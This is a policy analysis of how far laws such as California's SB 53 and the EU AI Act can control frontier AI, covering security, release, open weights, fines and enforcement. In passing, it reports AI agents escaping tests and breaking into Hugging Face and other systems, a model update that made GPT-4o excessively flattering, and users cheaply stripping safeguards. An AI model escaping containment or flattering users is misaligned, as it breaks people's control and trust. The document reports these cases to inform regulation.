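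SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the security practices it has described, while the EU's Code of Practice holds a signatory to its goal of keeping out certain kinds of attacker. Kodama and Chen note that meeting this goal may require stricter measures as a model nears completion. The EU's approach lets an inspector also test whether the measures meet the goal, which matters because a company can follow a weak security plan perfectly and still have its model stolen.

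The United States also briefly had an export control on model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that added advanced model weights to the list of controlled items. Officials never enforced the control on weights, and Holland & Knight notes that the remote-access rule formally removed it. The government now restricts the chips that a Chinese company can rent in Malaysia but no longer has that control on the export of a finished American model.

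Export controls on model weights would do little to stop a thief, who is already breaking the law. They would matter more for a company that wanted to install a model in a poorly protected data centre abroad. No law can reliably recover every copy of stolen weights, so nearly all the value of security rules comes from what companies do before a theft.

### Training and internal deployment

Very few companies can train a frontier model, and a regulator can find most of them from their chip purchases. The regulator will find it much harder to see what they do with a model before its release. A company may use the model to write code, run experiments or train the next model, and outsiders would notice only if something went wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during this period before release.

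The EU AI Act has an important gap for models that haven't been released. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that a model it uses only to speed up its own research isn't covered yet. The Code of Practice asks signatories to consider risks throughout a model's life, but a company that hasn't signed can rely on the wording of the Act.

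SB 53 addresses internal use more clearly, covering it in both the safety framework and the regular summaries that large developers send the state. But the law requires only a summary of "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that makes few assessments has little to report. The state also receives the summary after internal use has begun and can't order the company to stop.

The EU requires more of developers before they release a model than California does, though California's law, SB 53, covers more of what happens inside the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new model, summarizing its risk assessments and describing how far outsiders took part in them. It doesn't require the developer to involve outsiders or run any particular test. Companies that follow the EU's Code must normally let independent evaluators examine a model before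 its release.

Employees may be the best source of information about internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on catastrophic risk report concerns anonymously within the company, and to send them monthly updates on any investigation. In Europe, whistleblower protections for employees whose contracts fall under EU law became enforceable in August 2026, but American companies do much of their frontier research outside the EU. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need further measures if AI fully automates AI research. Those measures would depend on what officials could learn about work inside the company, because there might be no product to examine.

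A government could see much of how a company trains its models without any new science. It could station evaluators at the company, demand access to training records and require notice before a large training run. The company might respond by moving its training abroad, but it would need scarce chips there, and to escape American law entirely it would also have to move most of its senior staff.

### Release and hosted access

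Release is the clearest point at which a law can intervene. A company chooses a release date, and the government can require a report, a test or permission before then. If the company keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, it can also withdraw the model later without having to recover copies from users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering.

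A regulator can use the same control. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Some Italians used virtual private networks to get around the block, but most ordinary use stopped. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and ways for people to object to the use of their data.

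Withdrawing a model can't reverse a cyberattack that a customer has already carried out, or delete answers that a competitor has collected for distillation. Withdrawal also becomes harder as more people rely on the model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, paying users complained so strongly that the company brought it back within days.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight release removes most of these options. The developer can take down the original file, but people who have downloaded it can keep using it, change it or share it under another name. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a model's recall, but nobody has a list of everyone with a copy. The House committee says that a user can remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

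American companies have quickly adopted Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models received 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of those models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. The 60 per cent figure leaves out companies that run a model on their own computers, and it covers one service that attracts price-conscious users, so the national share could be higher or lower.

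Tracing the copies is harder still. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), as quoted on longform.social, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. A business could unknowingly be using one inside a product it bought from someone else.

The House committees recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also support American open-weight models that could compete on price. Such a ban can work because the government knows its own contractors and can check what they install. Cursor's maker has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*).

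But such a ban mainly protects the user, for example from a hidden flaw in the model or from dependence on a Chinese supplier. Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that companies should treat any model's output with suspicion, wherever the model comes from. DoorDash told the committees that it already does this.

The ban would not stop criminals from using the models. According to public reports cited by the House committee, an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a DeepSeek model with a freely available hacking tool. Because the attacker used downloaded weights, the developer could not cut off access by closing an account, as it could have with a hosted model.

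Running a model still takes chips. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and 16 is more practical. A criminal could rent 16 for about $32 an hour, at around $2 each. Chip controls can keep a country from training many such models, but they are a weak defence against a small group using one. Cloud companies could check their customers, but a group that owned its chips would avoid the check.

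### What one country can't reach, and what nobody can

People often confuse these two limits. The limit comes from jurisdiction if the problem would disappear once every government adopted and enforced the same rule. If the problem would remain even then, no law could solve it.

Jurisdiction limits what a law can reach. California can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights, and the United States can't send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without permission. Governments can reduce these limits through an international agreement, or by using something the foreign company needs, such as chips or customers, as leverage. The remote-access rule is an attempt to do this.

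A worldwide law could also have prevented the release of the DeepSeek model that the attacker in South Korea used. But it couldn't recover the copies now on people's computers or make researchers forget a published method. The things no law can control are therefore mostly those that have already spread. This is a reason to regulate before release, because by the time a regulator has evidence of harm from an open-weight model, it is usually too late to withdraw it.

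The distinction also weakens the common objection that regulation is pointless because China won't follow American rules. China's noncompliance would be a problem of jurisdiction, which diplomacy and chip controls might reduce, and it wouldn't show that AI is beyond the reach of law.

### The case that control is still possible

The strongest reason to think a law can matter is that a few companies in a few places still produce the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, but even ChinaTalk's broader estimate implies only about 14 per cent. In testimony to Congress, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American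 frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

If the leading companies are the first to develop a dangerous ability, rules for those few companies can affect when it appears and how well prepared everyone else is. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. Keeping it private for seven months gives hospitals time to fix them before a follower publishes a similar model. Withholding the model may also slow followers a little, because they train partly on the outputs of models the leaders release, a practice called distillation.

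The delay may be shorter for the abilities that matter most. The House committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Zhipu was already on a US trade blacklist. A law that binds the leading companies can therefore give people time to fix software, but it can't guarantee that other developers will never catch up.

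The table grades how far a law can control each part, assuming a government that is willing to enforce it.

| Part of development | Can officials see and count it? | Do few hold it? | Can it move or be replaced? | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Grade and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Mostly, though smugglers hide some | Yes | Smuggling and rental move access; substitutes are weak | Partly, by stopping later sales | **High:** physical, scarce and hard to replace |
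| Algorithms and know-how | No | No | Easily, through papers, staff and imitation | No | **Low:** ideas leave no count and nobody can recall them |
| Security of private weights | Yes, by testing the defences | Yes | A thief can copy the file in hours | No, once copies spread | **High before a theft:** inspectors can test the precautions |
| Training and internal use | Large runs partly; internal use hardly | Yes | With difficulty, because chips and staff must move | Partly, by stopping, but not if agents do harm outside | **Medium:** few companies, but officials see little without access |
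| Release and hosted access | Yes | Yes, for the strongest models | Users can switch to foreign or open-weight models | Largely, by withdrawing the model | **High:** a clear decision and a company that can reverse it |
| Open-weight models after release | Downloads partly; use hardly | No | Copies cross borders freely | No | **Very low:** a law can limit some users but can't recall the copies |

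## Whether breaking the rules costs more than it gains

A company that a law can reach may still do better by breaking it. The usual way to think about this comes from the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to crime in 1968. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of paying × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

The chance that a company will pay a penalty for breaking the rules is often smaller than it looks, because someone has to notice the breach, a regulator has to decide to act, and the penalty has to survive in court. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, the company pays only one time in eight.

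### The price of a week's delay

Suppose a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue is about to release a model. Its safety team asks for another week to finish a test that the company promised in its published framework. Waiting would cost $58 million, about a tenth of a week's revenue.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if the attorney general were certain to win, the company would come out $57 million ahead by skipping the test. The $3 million penalty that New York and Illinois will be able to impose for a repeat violation hardly changes this.

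The EU can impose much larger fines. *Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For this company, 3 per cent is $900 million. Waiting is cheaper once the chance of paying that fine exceeds 58 ÷ 900, or about 6 per cent.

But that is the maximum, and the Commission must keep fines proportionate to the gravity and length of the breach. It can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) mentions an €890 million fine that the Commission announced against Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. That law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, and Google's parent company had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so the fine was roughly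 a fortieth of the maximum. The table shows the effect of a similar reduction here.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance needed to deter a breach that saves one week ($58 million) | Chance needed if it saves four weeks ($232 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | Can't deter | Can't deter |
| New York and Illinois, maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | Can't deter | Can't deter |
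| EU, maximum | $900 million | 6% | 26% |
| EU, a fortieth of the maximum | $22.5 million | Can't deter | Can't deter |

The Google case involved different conduct, so it's a poor guide to how much the Commission would fine a company for skipping a safety test. The AI Act also requires fines to be "dissuasive", which gives the Commission a reason to consider how much the company gained. Still, a company's lawyers will estimate the likely fine as well as the maximum.

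Delay weakens the threat further. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and time spent in court doesn't count. If the company discounts future money by 10 per cent a year, a $900 million fine five years away is equivalent to a fine of about $559 million today. The chance of a fine needed to deter the one-week breach then rises from 6 to 10 per cent.

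### What the sum leaves out

SB 53 caps the fine for each violation but doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat one skipped test as a single violation or count every day the model stayed on sale without the test. The state would have to prove 58 violations, and win the maximum fine for each, before the fines matched the company's gain.

A court can also order a company to change what it does, as California has asked the court to do in its lawsuit against OpenAI. A company couldn't treat such an order as a one-off expense.

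Losing a market would probably cost a developer the most. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine one that refuses. Suppose the company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or about $115 million a week. A four-week halt in sales there would cost it about $460 million, and a 13 per cent chance of that loss would be enough to make it wait.

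In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the procedural rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach. This power is close to the severe final sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator needed. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could do more damage than a fine.

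Reputation can matter even when the law is weak. If investors value the company at $500 billion, a 0.02 per cent fall in its value costs them $100 million, more than the week's delay would have. Business customers may also avoid a supplier that skips its own safety tests, if they find out. But investors might punish the company just as much for releasing its model after a rival's.

These considerations make SB 53 stronger than its fine suggests. Its ban on false statements and its requirement that companies follow their published frameworks could give customers, investors and other regulators grounds to act. But most of that pressure would come from outside the law and would depend on people learning what the company had done.

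### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office relied on talks with developers instead. Before the enforcement powers took effect, an official said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information, examine models, require changes and impose fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission still describes talks as its first choice, with the formal powers available where talks aren't enough.

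The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

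Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. It asked for that summary and for an account of how they complied with copyright law. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to some developers because it had recently been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

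Companies had to answer, despite the title "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI *system*, but any answer it gives must be accurate. These requests were about *models*, which the European Commission handles under a different clause, Article 91. Under that clause a developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

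The break-ins by AI agents led the AI Office to send formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

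If the Commission decided that a company's voluntary answers weren't good enough, it could ask again and fine the company for refusing. This is an advantage over California's law and over METR's investigation at OpenAI, which needed OpenAI's consent.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported nothing further. The Commission has so far fined nobody under these rules.

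The companies would have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument against the companies, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

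The official's reading makes sense as policy, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. The law's text supports it less well, because escaping from a test isn't the same as being placed on the market. If the courts reject this reading, the chance of a fine for this kind of incident could fall to nearly zero, however large the maximum fine is. If the company already sells related models in Europe, the argument about risk assessment may be safer, because it can rely on duties that apply to those models.

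Even a strong case would take time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. If fined, the company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, although the court can also increase it.

### Who does the enforcing

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team 38. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly different count of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies, about one for each member of the compliance team.

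The Commission has proposed 38 more posts to help with enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Those two teams would have 110 people if they got all 38 posts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The number of staff may matter less than what they focus on. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few companies that build the most capable models. That seems right, because a dozen specialists could learn a good deal about five companies but very little about 50. The AI Office can also draw on outside experts, including a 60-person scientific panel that held a special meeting on loss of control in October.

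The staff also have unusually strong powers. The procedural rules let the Commission ask for the same access to a model that the company's employees have, including access to its weights and source code. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This would make it harder for a company to study the tests and prepare for them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. But the Commission says it has only sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, so nobody outside knows how well its staff could use that access.

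### Learning about breaches from insiders

A small regulator can't watch every training run, so it needs employees to come forward. The AI Office runs a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers of general-purpose models, including engineers and contractors. They can write in any official EU language through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Follow-up matters because a first tip rarely contains enough to prove a breach. According to Help Net Security, the general complaints tool isn't anonymous and can't be used for complaints about developers' duties for these models.

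Anonymity protects employees less in a small company. If only four people knew about a cancelled test, managers could probably work out who reported it. The employee then needs legal protection against dismissal, and EU protection may not extend to an engineer with a Californian contract.

SB 53 applies to that engineer, but its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards critics had wanted.

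"Illusion" is probably too strong, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. The gap is in protection for reporting dangers that break no law. SB 53 protects a safety researcher who reports that a model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has obeyed every rule, but it may not protect a programmer on another team who reports the same evidence.

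SB 53 also protects a report only if it goes to certain recipients. These include the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem, but not journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

That list gained practical importance on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

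The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has good reason to control sensitive information, since a careless message could reveal how to copy a model or get past its safeguards. But it can also use a confidentiality policy as an excuse to dismiss someone who has become a nuisance. If a covered employee sues under SB 53 and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.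 Talking only to METR probably wouldn't count as making a protected report.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from reporting breaches even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because they may not know what the company would dismiss them for. Suppose ten people know about a breach and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If fear halves each person's chance to 5 per cent, that figure drops to 40 per cent. If one report in eight ends in a fine, the company's chance of being fined falls from about 8 per cent to 5 per cent. In the example of the week's delay, that drop would make skipping the test worthwhile even with the EU's maximum fine.

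Legislators could reduce this effect fairly easily by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report, with rules on how to send them sensitive material. Embedded evaluators will be much less useful if the staff they meet are afraid to talk to them.

### Pressure from Washington on Brussels

The companies the EU is most likely to fine are American, and the US government objects to such fines. Soares reports that after the Commission announced the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension.

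A threat of tariffs could affect how much companies are fined under the AI Act, even if the law stays the same. If officials expect a large fine to start a trade dispute, they may choose a small one or accept promises from the company instead. The Google fine shows that the Commission will still penalise American companies, but that the penalty can be a small fraction of the maximum.

By contrast, European researchers and campaign groups sent the Commission a letter before its new powers began, urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, thinks the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years. On that estimate, the Commission has until about February to show that it will do more than ask questions. The EU has shown that it can give way on timing by postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems, but that delay doesn't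 affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### Preemption and the American elections

In the United States, the companies' best chance of avoiding a state penalty may be to get rid of the state law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

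The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on preemption, can weaken the state laws it targets even if it never passes. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, and a company that thinks Congress may abolish them has a reason to put off preparing. States may also hesitate to hire specialists to enforce a law that Congress could soon override.

Trump's position makes a strong federal replacement for state rules unlikely. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A preemptive federal law written on those terms could remove the duties in state laws and replace them with little.

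AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. That makes it harder for either party to defend abolishing state safety laws. The poll is weaker evidence of support for any particular rule, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still care more about prices or health care when voting.

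Democrats made sweeping gains in the House, the Senate and governors' races in November. The Straits Times reports that lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, and that Trump may clash with the incoming Democratic Congress. Trump can veto a new AI law, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override him. But committees can hold hearings and subpoena a company's records without the president's approval. From January, Congress could therefore make breaches more likely to be discovered, even if it can't raise the penalty.

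The states can act without Congress. Voters elect the attorneys general who enforce the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so public worry about AI gives those officials a reason to bring cases. It could also tempt them to choose cases for publicity. Either way, a company that thinks an attorney general will look for a case against it has to expect a higher chance of being sued than it would from the text of SB 53 alone.
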